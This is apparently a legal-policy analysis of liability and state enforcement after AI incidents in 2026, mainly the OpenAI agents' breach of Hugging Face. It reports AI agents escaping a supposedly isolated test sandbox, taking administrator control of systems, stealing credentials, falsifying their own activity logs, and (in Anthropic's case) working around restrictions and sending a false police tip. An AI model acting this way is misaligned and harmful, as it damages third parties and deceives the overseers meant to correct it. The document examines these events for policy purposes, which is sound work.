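California's case is the most relevant to frontier AI because it concerns how a developer tests its models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state says OpenAI had told the public that it kept such tests under strict control. It also says the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped.

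The title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute, not SB 53, possibly in part because these older laws apply whether or not an incident meets SB 53's narrow definitions. They also let the state seek more remedies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists binding orders to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the violations.

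The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation, and the state may recover far more for OpenAI's statements about safety than for its agents' conduct. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident were one violation, the penalties against two defendants would come to about $400,000. If the court counted each Californian who received a misleading safety promise, the maximum for a million people would be $2.5 billion per defendant. California courts have accepted something like the second method. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, with individual communications counted as violations.

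*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports OpenAI's response to the suit. Its spokesman said the suit singles out one company over a problem every major lab has found. The company also said it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since the breach. The first point is a weak defense because other companies' failures do not excuse OpenAI's, and the court rejected a similar defense from tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*. The second could matter more, since a judge has less reason to order changes that a company has already made.

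The nuisance claim is legally riskier, because OpenAI can argue that the breach harmed one company's property and that the public has no shared right to unhacked computers. The state's best reply is that agents able to break into any machine on the internet threaten everyone who uses it. If a judge accepts this, an abatement order could require sealed test environments, constant monitoring and outside inspections. Such an order would impose several of the duties that SB 1047 would have imposed by statute, but it would bind only OpenAI and would take years of litigation unless the judge granted a preliminary injunction.

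The subpoena has also proved weaker in practice than in theory. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If a company refuses to hand over more, the Attorney General has to ask a judge to compel it. A reporting statute avoids part of this dispute by specifying in advance what the company must send.

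### Enforcement under SB 1047

SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General a lawsuit designed for frontier developers. The bill as passed let the Attorney General seek a penalty from a developer only if the violation did one of the following:

- caused death or bodily harm
- harmed property, or led to its theft or misappropriation
- posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety

The harm did not have to be a catastrophe. If the developer in the hospital case had broken the bill's rules on safeguards, one patient's brain injury would have been enough, as long as the state could prove the violation caused it. The Hugging Face breach might also have qualified, because the agents used stolen credentials.

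The final bill kept the 10 and 30 percent caps that Weil had criticized, but applied them to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. A court would have used average cloud prices at the time of training, so a developer with cheap chips of its own would have gained nothing. For a model with a computing cost of $200 million, the limits are

first violation: 10% × $200 million = $20 million

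each later violation: 30% × $200 million = $60 million

A developer that committed three violations could have owed up to $140 million. The bill did not specify whether a "subsequent" violation had to follow an earlier court judgment, and a developer would surely have argued that it had to.

The formula had the advantage of setting higher penalties for larger models. But if the hospital attack did $1 billion of harm, the $20 million penalty would be 2 percent of that. A developer that saw a 1 in 100 chance of such an attack before release would have faced an expected penalty of $200,000, which adds little to the threat of private lawsuits.

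The California Legislature also let the Attorney General recover monetary damages, punitive damages and legal costs, and let courts order any other appropriate relief. The Attorney General could seek an injunction without showing harm. Companies renting out large computing clusters faced much smaller penalties, of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. Oddly, those penalties did not require harm either, so a cluster operator could have paid for failing to identify a customer, while a developer that skipped a weapons test would have paid nothing until somebody was hurt or in imminent danger.

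In a case about reasonable care, the state's lawyers would have used the four statutory factors to decide what to look for. Suppose a developer promised a trial with 30 biology students, skipped it, and had no other test for biological weapons. The broken promise and the weak investigation would both count against it. If its protocol was otherwise better than its rivals', that would count in its favor. A judge or jury could rule either way, because no factor was conclusive.

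### The dispute over suing before harm

Earlier versions of SB 1047 let the Attorney General seek penalties for violations that had harmed nobody. Anthropic objected in a July 2024 letter to legislators, and the August amendments added the requirement of harm or imminent danger. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best, and that if officials could penalize plans they thought inadequate, developers would spend their effort on satisfying the officials. It preferred to let developers choose their own precautions and hold them responsible if those precautions failed to prevent a catastrophe. The quality of the safety plan would then be one factor in judging whether the developer had been careful.

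This objection resembles Weil's criticism of the same bill, and it is serious where the duty is vague. An official who dislikes a developer's tests may be wrong, and a $20 million penalty for a disagreement about method would encourage companies to copy the last plan the state accepted.

Supporters of the original version answered that a suit after a catastrophe comes too late. It does not help the people who died, and a company facing claims larger than its assets has no money left to pay a penalty. The amended bill kept injunctions, so the state could still have gone to court before anyone was hurt. But if a developer that skips a test risks only an order to run it, the developer loses nothing by waiting to see whether the state notices.

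The exception for imminent danger had a similar flaw. To show that releasing an untested model threatened public safety, the Attorney General would have needed evidence of what the model could do, which would have come from the test the developer had not run. It would have been easier to penalize a company that found a danger through testing and released the model anyway than a company that never tested.

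SB 53 suggests a way to settle the argument. It allows penalties before any harm occurs, but mainly for breaches of duties that an outsider can check, such as publishing a framework, reporting an incident and keeping a specific promise. Anthropic endorsed the law in September 2025. Its objection has much less force against these duties, because an official can determine whether a developer ran a promised test without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

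### Penalties under the laws in force

The enacted laws are broader than SB 1047 in one respect, because the state can act before harm occurs, but their penalties are much smaller.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may sue for penalties | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Penalty before harm | Only for an imminent threat | Yes | Yes |
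| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Route to an injunction | The bill itself | The Unfair Competition Law | An older law against repeated illegality in business |

New York's legislature had set penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendments cut both by 90 percent. California's SB 53 was also weakened, and Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes this to lobbying by the technology industry.

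The Illinois law also leaves enforcement to the state. If a developer lied in a framework or an audit report, the Attorney General could also use the state's consumer fraud statute, which allows injunctions against a company that is about to deceive people.

California's SB 53 provides for civil penalties but has no provision for ordering a developer to comply. The Attorney General should be able to seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law instead, because a breach of almost any law can be an "unlawful" practice under that statute. SB 53's savings clause supports this argument. New York's older law requires repeated or persistent illegality, so a single skipped test might not be enough.

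All these sums are small for the companies concerned. The maximum penalty under SB 53, $1 million, is less than one day's revenue even for a developer that only just reaches the $500 million revenue threshold. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was roughly $13 billion, or about $1 million every 40 minutes. The $20 million penalty under SB 1047 would have been about 13 hours of OpenAI's revenue.

A company deciding whether to run a slow test compares the penalty for skipping it with the cost of delay. If a new model would raise OpenAI's 2025 revenue by 5 percent and the test takes three weeks, waiting would cost about $37 million in sales. A $1 million penalty would not persuade the company to wait, even if the state were certain to find out. The pressure to comply therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as bad publicity, an injunction, or a private plaintiff who uses the violation to prove negligence.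 Legislators could increase the penalty without changing the duties by charging it for each day a violation continues or by tying it to revenue.

### The "speed limits" bill

Bonta's support for new legislation suggests that he does not think his existing powers are enough. On December 7, 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act with Bonta as a sponsor. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) describes the bill's limits as "speed limits" for AI.

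The bill is aimed at recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable ones. Large frontier developers would publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would check the figures. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could then do three things:

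- limit the computing power a developer uses to build more capable systems
- delay or restrict a developer's internal use of models that automate AI research
- require a minimum share of computing power for reducing risks

The Attorney General's office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the caps would apply to the five fastest-moving labs and that the office would adjust them every quarter.

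Suppose one of those labs has a million chips and uses 300,000 of them to develop its next model. A cap of 20 percent would make it move 100,000 to other work, even though it had hurt nobody and broken no promise. Neither tort law nor the Unfair Competition Law gives anyone a comparable power. The cap would also apply to five competitors, so none of them would fall behind the others by obeying it. An injunction against OpenAI would leave its rivals free to continue.

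A state emergency office would have to decide how fast a handful of companies may do research, and it might have little basis for choosing 20 percent over 30. A developer could also move the work to another state, leaving a court to decide how far California's authority extends. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's proposals. The draft would probably block Becker's bill because the bill specifically regulates the development of models. It would probably not block Bonta's suit, which relies on laws that apply to every business.

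Bonta maintains that existing laws apply to AI companies. White (2026) reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Bonta also backed bills on developers' liability and on extra reporting under SB 53, and that his office is monitoring compliance with that law. Officials often ask for more power, so his support is only modest evidence that they need it. Still, he has more experience than most in trying to get information about a loss of control from a developer when no statute clearly requires the developer to provide it.

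### The Justice Department

President Trump prefers existing law to new safeguards, but he has gone further than Sacks and Bessent by saying that the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, according to Eastland. The White House task force that warned developers in October likewise threatened consequences without specifying them.

Legal experts told Eastland that federal officials may find today's laws on hacking and defective products too weak for this purpose. Product liability is mostly state law, and the Justice Department has no general power to enforce it. If an AI agent damaged government computers, the government could sue like any other victim. It could also prosecute hacking, but it would have to prove intent, which would be very difficult if the agent had escaped by accident. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, said it was unsettled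 whether AI companies are responsible for securing their models so that they don't contribute to harm.

Federal prosecutors also need a statute for any criminal charge, because there are no federal common-law crimes. The government can occasionally bring a civil suit without one. In *In re Debs* (1895), the Supreme Court upheld a government injunction against a railroad strike, even though no statute clearly authorized the suit, because the strike was obstructing the mail and interstate commerce. A Justice Department lawyer might argue that an AI agent spreading through the country's networks does the same. Modern courts have been more cautious. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the US Attorney General could not sue a city over police abuse without permission from Congress, which did not give it until 1994.

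These precedents might support an emergency order against a model that was already attacking railways or hospitals, but they give the department no good way to require a test or inspect a shutdown system before an attack. Congress could create one, and the AI LEAD Act would let the US Attorney General sue developers, but the administration has resisted new AI rules. The department's clearest instruction on AI so far came in December 2025, when Trump told it to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

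### Public and private suits together

A state's lawsuit can help people who bring their own. If the widow from the pathogen case sues a developer that California is already suing over the same skipped test, her lawyers can ask the developer for the documents it gave the state, which saves them much of the work of deciding what to look for. They usually can't get those documents from the Attorney General's investigators, who must keep them confidential.

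If the state wins at trial, she may not have to prove the facts it has already proved. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), federal regulators had proved that a company misled its shareholders, and the Supreme Court let a shareholder use that finding in a private suit. She would still have to prove that the skipped test led to her husband's death. A settlement would help her much less, because companies rarely admit anything when they settle. This gives a developer a strong reason to settle with the state before trial.

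Both suits draw on the same assets. SB 1047 would have sent penalties to a state fund for law enforcement, with no rule that victims be paid first. This makes no difference as long as the company is solvent. In a liquidation, federal bankruptcy law puts penalties behind ordinary unsecured claims. In the earlier example, where $8 million is left for $80 million of unsecured claims, a family owed $5 million would still receive $500,000 if a $40 million state penalty were added, and the state would receive nothing. If the penalty ranked equally with the other claims, the family would receive about $333,000. The ranking is less automatic in a reorganization, but a creditor who objects to the plan must receive at least as much as in a liquidation.

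Bankruptcy halts private claims against a developer, but a state can usually continue a case that protects public safety. An Attorney General could therefore still obtain an order to contain a dangerous model when the developer can no longer pay its victims, although the state cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy.

Double recovery is mainly a problem when the state seeks compensation. A penalty punishes the company, so a victim's damages do not duplicate it. But the Florida Attorney General's Office wants damages on behalf of the state's people, some of whom may also sue. SB 1047 had the same problem, because it let the Attorney General recover damages without specifying whose losses they covered. Federal antitrust law addresses this by subtracting whatever a court has already awarded for the same injury. An AI statute could do the same, and could specify whether punitive damages won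 by the state reduce those available to victims.

The harder problem is that Attorneys General choose whom to sue. Voters elect them in most states, and many later run for governor. Seven of the eight states that sued in October have Republican Attorneys General, while Bonta is a Democrat, so suspicion of OpenAI is bipartisan. But all the state suits here are against OpenAI, even though Anthropic had also disclosed a breach by October. The scale of the Hugging Face attack may justify the difference. Suing a famous company also attracts more attention, and Bonta's office announced its case under the title *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

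Courts offer some protection against abuse. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking the Texas Attorney General's investigation of Media Matters, a watchdog group, because the investigation was probably retaliation for the group's critical reporting. A developer targeted for its political speech could make the same argument. A developer would find it much harder to show that an official had spared a rival for political reasons, and nobody can easily force an Attorney General to sue. Precise duties and published audits would make such favoritism easier to see. Keeping their own right to sue would best protect people who have already been hurt.

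## The incidents of 2026 and the first year of state law

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best test so far of how tort law and statutes apply to the same event. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets that other developers share. Both companies published accounts of the attack, so the facts are clearer than in most lawsuits over AI.

### The breach

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and of a research model that it never intended to release. It had switched off some safeguards because refusals would have made that ability hard to measure. The models ran as agents in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they escaped and searched for the answers to their test, which they inferred Hugging Face might have.

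Between July 11 and 13, the agents took over parts of Hugging Face's production systems. In a technical report, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they had also used an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs, and someone's account on a service OpenAI has not named.

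OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem earlier.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in the research environment reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this activity |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | It took the service offline, made fixes and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
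| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI system | The next day it asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led investigators to the connection | It stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. The company had taken a week after the intrusion ended to connect the attack with its own test. Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had ended and the FBI had learned of it.

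The first statement described the test environment as highly isolated and left out the warnings of May, June and early July. The technical report included those warnings five weeks later, after what Fortune (2026) described as significant pressure from security researchers and executives. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined how the models had behaved. But Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that OpenAI had limited their review to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, and that they had agreed not to examine its safeguards or its response. The independent review therefore provides very little evidence about whether the company was careless, though it provides a good deal about the agents.

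### Who could sue

Hugging Face has the strongest claim, and the timeline would help it prove negligence. A jury would hear that OpenAI found agents in control of an internal service and restarted its hacking tests two days later. OpenAI also concedes that guardrails it already uses for its public products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. Using guardrails it already had would have placed little burden on OpenAI, so the Hand formula favors Hugging Face.

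OpenAI could answer that it had fixed the flaw it knew about, and that the agents later escaped through an undiscovered one. This defends its repairs well, but it doesn't do much to excuse its monitoring, because a company testing whether a model can find new flaws should expect the model to find some.

Causation is much easier to prove here than in the hospital attack, because no human criminal was involved and the two companies' records match. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation.

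Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials, hire forensic specialists and keep its staff working around the clock. Most of this loss is purely financial, so the economic loss rule may bar Hugging Face from recovering it. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused to compensate businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove people out of the neighborhood, because the leak had not injured anyone in those businesses or damaged their property. Hugging Face's claim is stronger than theirs because it was the direct target. A court might also treat a server that needs rebuilding as damaged property. Copied files are harder to treat that way, because the owner still has the originals.

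The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, would compensate these losses more readily. Victims can sue under it if their losses reach $5,000 in a year, and the cost of investigating and repairing the damage counts. But the statute requires intentional access, and OpenAI's staff never intended the agents to enter Hugging Face. It also rules out civil suits for negligent software design. A negligence claim would require only carelessness, but it would cover these losses less readily, so Hugging Face might recover little under either.

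A contract could help because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and contract law routinely compensates financial loss. The outcome would depend on the terms, including whether they cover agents that log in with other people's credentials. Strict liability, which Porcaro proposed in response to this breach, would remove the need to prove carelessness but would not settle the dispute over financial loss.

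Suppose Hugging Face spent $3 million on its response, a court allowed it to recover $500,000 of that, and the trial cost $2 million. Suing would leave it $1.5 million worse off even though it won. Even the full $3 million would equal only about two hours of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. Hugging Face also has business reasons to avoid a fight with one of the largest AI developers. OpenAI's first statement included a remark from Hugging Face's chief executive thanking OpenAI for its collaboration, and OpenAI has given Hugging Face special access to its models for security work.

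Hugging Face's users had even less reason to sue. The company advised them to replace their access tokens as a precaution. If 100,000 users each lost half an hour worth $20, the total would be $2 million, but no user would hire a lawyer to recover $20. A class action could combine the claims, though a court would probably reject them because the losses were purely financial.

OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident", but compensatory damages cover only the harm the agents did to Hugging Face, not the harm they might have done to a hospital. Weil designed his punitive damages proposal for near misses like this one. But *State Farm v. Campbell* normally limits punitive damages to less than ten times compensation, so $3 million in compensation would allow a punitive award of less than $30 million. Hugging Face would also first have to show that OpenAI had been much worse than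 careless, and the June and July warnings are the best evidence that it was.

### The duties in force in July

New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law were not yet in effect, which leaves California's SB 53.

The state said the law's reporting rule did not apply either. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the attack killed or injured nobody and caused no catastrophe, and that it began in a safety evaluation, which the law excludes.

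The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the exclusion for evaluations belongs to the clause on models that deceive their developers and covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing hacking ability. Mission Local reports METR's finding that the agents falsified parts of their own activity logs, which looks like the kind of deception the clause describes. The state would still have had to show that this deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. A swarm of agents that can evade its developer and break into another company arguably does increase that risk materially, so Snow's reading is reasonable but not the only possible one.

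Other duties in SB 53 may have applied. OpenAI's next summary of risks from internal use should have dealt with the agents, if testing a model counts as using it. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The company had to follow its own safety framework as well. If OpenAI had promised in that framework to seal its test environments or respond to every serious alert, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty without proving any harm.

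Legislators had considered a stricter law. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, amendments made some incidents reportable only if they caused actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

How useful a report would have been depends on when the reporting period started. SB 53 allows developers 15 days to report, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed 72 hours.

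| Event that starts the clock | Report due under a 72-hour rule | Report due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reach the internet, May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| Monitoring alert, June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Discovery of the compromised service, July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| Discovery of the link to Hugging Face, July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

The agents began taking over Hugging Face's systems on July 11. If any of the first three events had started a 72-hour deadline, a report would have been due before then. With a 15-day deadline, only the first event would have required a report in time. If the duty had started when OpenAI learned about Hugging Face, even the 72-hour deadline would have fallen two days after the company's public disclosure. A reporting law therefore gives early warning only if it covers the agents' escape as well as the damage they cause.

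State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right about reporting, because that bill covered unrequested behavior that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. It is much less certain that officials would have done anything useful with a report on June 30, since OpenAI's own responders had the same facts and let the test run.

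### Testing, containment and shutdown

A duty to test would not have prevented the breach, since OpenAI was already testing. If anything, a law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities gives models more opportunities to escape. Such a law also needs to require developers to contain and monitor the models during tests. Subramanyam wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act, and by late August OpenAI was asking for something similar.

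OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to models in training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information.

The word "could" may extend this definition to near misses, which is an improvement on a rule based on injuries, but the definition is still narrow. An agent that took over its developer's own network might not count until it threatened somebody else, and one that vandalized a public website might never count. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not disclosed. It could fall outside OpenAI's own proposal if no confidential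 information was at risk.

A shutdown capability would not have helped Hugging Face either, because the intrusion ended a week before OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI could have stopped the test in June, but the staff on duty decided not to. SB 1047 would have required a written protocol for when the developer would carry out a full shutdown. A vague protocol would have left the decision with the same people, but if OpenAI's had listed unauthorized control of an internal system as a reason to stop, the July 5 discovery would have kept the tests from resuming on July 7.

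The events after July 20 are better evidence for a shutdown duty. OpenAI stopped the hacking test quickly, but did not report until July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. It stopped training and running the main model on July 25, and on July 29 it found one more version still active. Agents had been gaining more control of OpenAI's own systems as recently as July 19. Nine days is a long time to find every copy of a model that has just attacked another company, and an inspector could have discovered this weakness by asking for a shutdown drill.

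### What Attorneys General could do

Before the breach, California's Attorney General had the legal power to issue a subpoena or to sue over a practice that OpenAI was about to continue. But the office did not know there was anything to investigate, because the warnings stayed inside the company.

The states moved fairly quickly after July 21. Fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter on August 3 telling it to preserve everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The letter made a lawsuit foreseeable, so deleting records afterward would have been risky. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI three weeks later. California revealed its own subpoena in October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, and sued 118 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

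OpenAI's own timeline supports much of California's complaint about weak safeguards and monitoring. It is weaker evidence for the claim that OpenAI deceived the public, because that claim depends on what the company had promised and what the people making the promises knew. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' communications in early July.

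All of these actions began with a disclosure that no AI safety law required. Hugging Face might have traced the attack without that disclosure, because it had found the name of OpenAI's server, but a smaller victim with fewer security staff might not have.

### Anthropic's disclosures and the White House demand

On October 9 Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one version had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

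Almost nobody could sue over this. If an officer had spent half an hour on the tip, the city would have lost perhaps $30. The family of a murder victim might be upset to learn that a machine had invented evidence, but negligence law rarely compensates distress alone. Laws against false police reports normally require the person reporting to know the report is false, which would be hard to prove against a company that did not know its model had sent one. A government agency whose website an agent had misused would have a claim only if it could show some damage.

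State law did not help either, because a false tip that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident under SB 53 and would not be one under the RAISE Act. An Attorney General could have issued a subpoena if anyone had alerted the office, and could sue if Anthropic had misdescribed its controls. A testing duty would again have made no difference, because some of the actions happened during tests. A rule against live internet access in tests would have prevented those, and Anthropic adopted such a rule for its internal evaluations after finding the problem.

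The same false tip would be much more serious if a thousand agents each sent a plausible version of it. That is a good reason to report the first one to officials, but tort law gives nobody an incentive to do so.

On the same day as Anthropic's report, the White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents. The demand would have covered the tip, the government websites and the warnings at OpenAI, because it is not limited to deaths or large losses. But it is much less precise than a statute, since it does not define "incident" or "immediately". One developer might report every loss of control during testing, of which OpenAI had more than 80, while another might report none.

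The task force also could not fine a developer for staying silent, because Congress had never authorized its demand. It could threaten to cancel the developer's government contracts, or ask the Federal Trade Commission to act if the developer had publicly agreed to disclose and then had not. Those are real threats to a developer that sells to the government. But existing law mostly does not require the disclosure that officials were asking for, even though those officials say existing law is enough.

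### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's record so far is hard to assess because incident reports and summaries of internal risk are confidential. The public can check whether a developer published a document, but not whether the developer did what it describes.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, had the same difficulty. At the August hearing she said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was no secret that, when the law passed, none of the frontier companies had met its thresholds for reporting an incident. Her doubt shows that a senior legislator had no good way to find out whether companies were complying seven months after the law took effect, though it doesn't prove that any of them broke it.

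Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's own remark that the law "does a little, not enough". Events have mostly supported ARI's warning. Reporters uncovered the German incident, and the rest of the public evidence came from companies that chose to publish it.

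The law has also done little to stop developers from weakening their promises. According to a Future of Life Institute index cited by KQED, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if they approached certain danger levels. SB 53 permits this as long as developers publish material changes to their frameworks.

Mission Local's September review of the law mentions no penalties imposed under it, and Bonta's November suit relied on older statutes. The law may still have had some effect. A developer that knows the state can penalize a broken promise may run a test it would otherwise have skipped, and nobody would hear about that decision.

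Two research institutes assessed this approach in the autumn. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence. Legislators who act too early may lock in bad rules, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. The law tries to escape this dilemma by letting companies design their own precautions and disclose the results, and by giving the government ways to check them. The study calls SB 53 a critical first step and argues that California must now do three more things:

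- build up its capacity for independent evaluation
- make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents
- prepare for AI that improves itself without human researchers

In a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Bailey also supports starting with transparency, and values the law for holding developers to their safety commitments. The two institutes differ mainly in emphasis. Bailey has doubts about detailed rules and is therefore cautious about adding more. The Carnegie group thinks disclosure is useful only if somebody verifies it, and that the evidence should lead to further policy.

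The breach supports the Carnegie group's position more than Bailey's, because a law meant to generate evidence about AI risk did not require a report on the most informative incident of its first year. The group's members are well placed to understand the law, though some have since taken jobs that give them an interest in it. One now works for the state emergency office that receives incident reports, and another for Anthropic.

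The study also treats some basic matters as undecided, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports. Officials can't easily penalize a developer for a vague framework before anyone has decided how specific it must be. This partly excuses the lack of visible enforcement and is a reason not to treat the first year as a fair test of the whole approach.

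Newsom has accepted that the law needs additions. On September 18, almost two years after he vetoed SB 1047, he ordered state agencies to recommend policies on mandatory independent verification, auditors based inside companies, kill switches and wider incident reporting. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the recommendations were due on November 16, the day Bonta sued. It also describes a new California law, SB 813, that sets up a system of government-approved auditors whom developers may choose to hire. If someone later sues the developer, the audit is relevant to its liability but does not decide the case. This gives careful developers some benefit in court, though not the immunity that Ball proposed, but a developer with something to hide can decline the audit.

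The incidents of 2026 cannot show how common such failures are. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes by their agents, but they may have had more escapes than their rivals or may only have looked harder for them. KQED makes the same point about the developers that had disclosed nothing by late July. Treating disclosed incidents as a measure of danger would penalize the most open companies.

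The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence of safety. If five developers with equal and independent risks each went a year without one, that record would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a yearly risk for each developer of anywhere between almost zero and 45 percent. It therefore gives little support to either side of the dispute.

One year is also too short to separate the effect of SB 53 from everything else that changed. OpenAI slowed its development and rebuilt its test systems after the breach, while answering to investors, customers, legislators and at least 15 Attorneys General. California's first anonymized summary of incident reports is due from January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws also take effect. If the summary lists no incidents, developers may have had none, they may not have reported them, or the legal definition may have excluded them.
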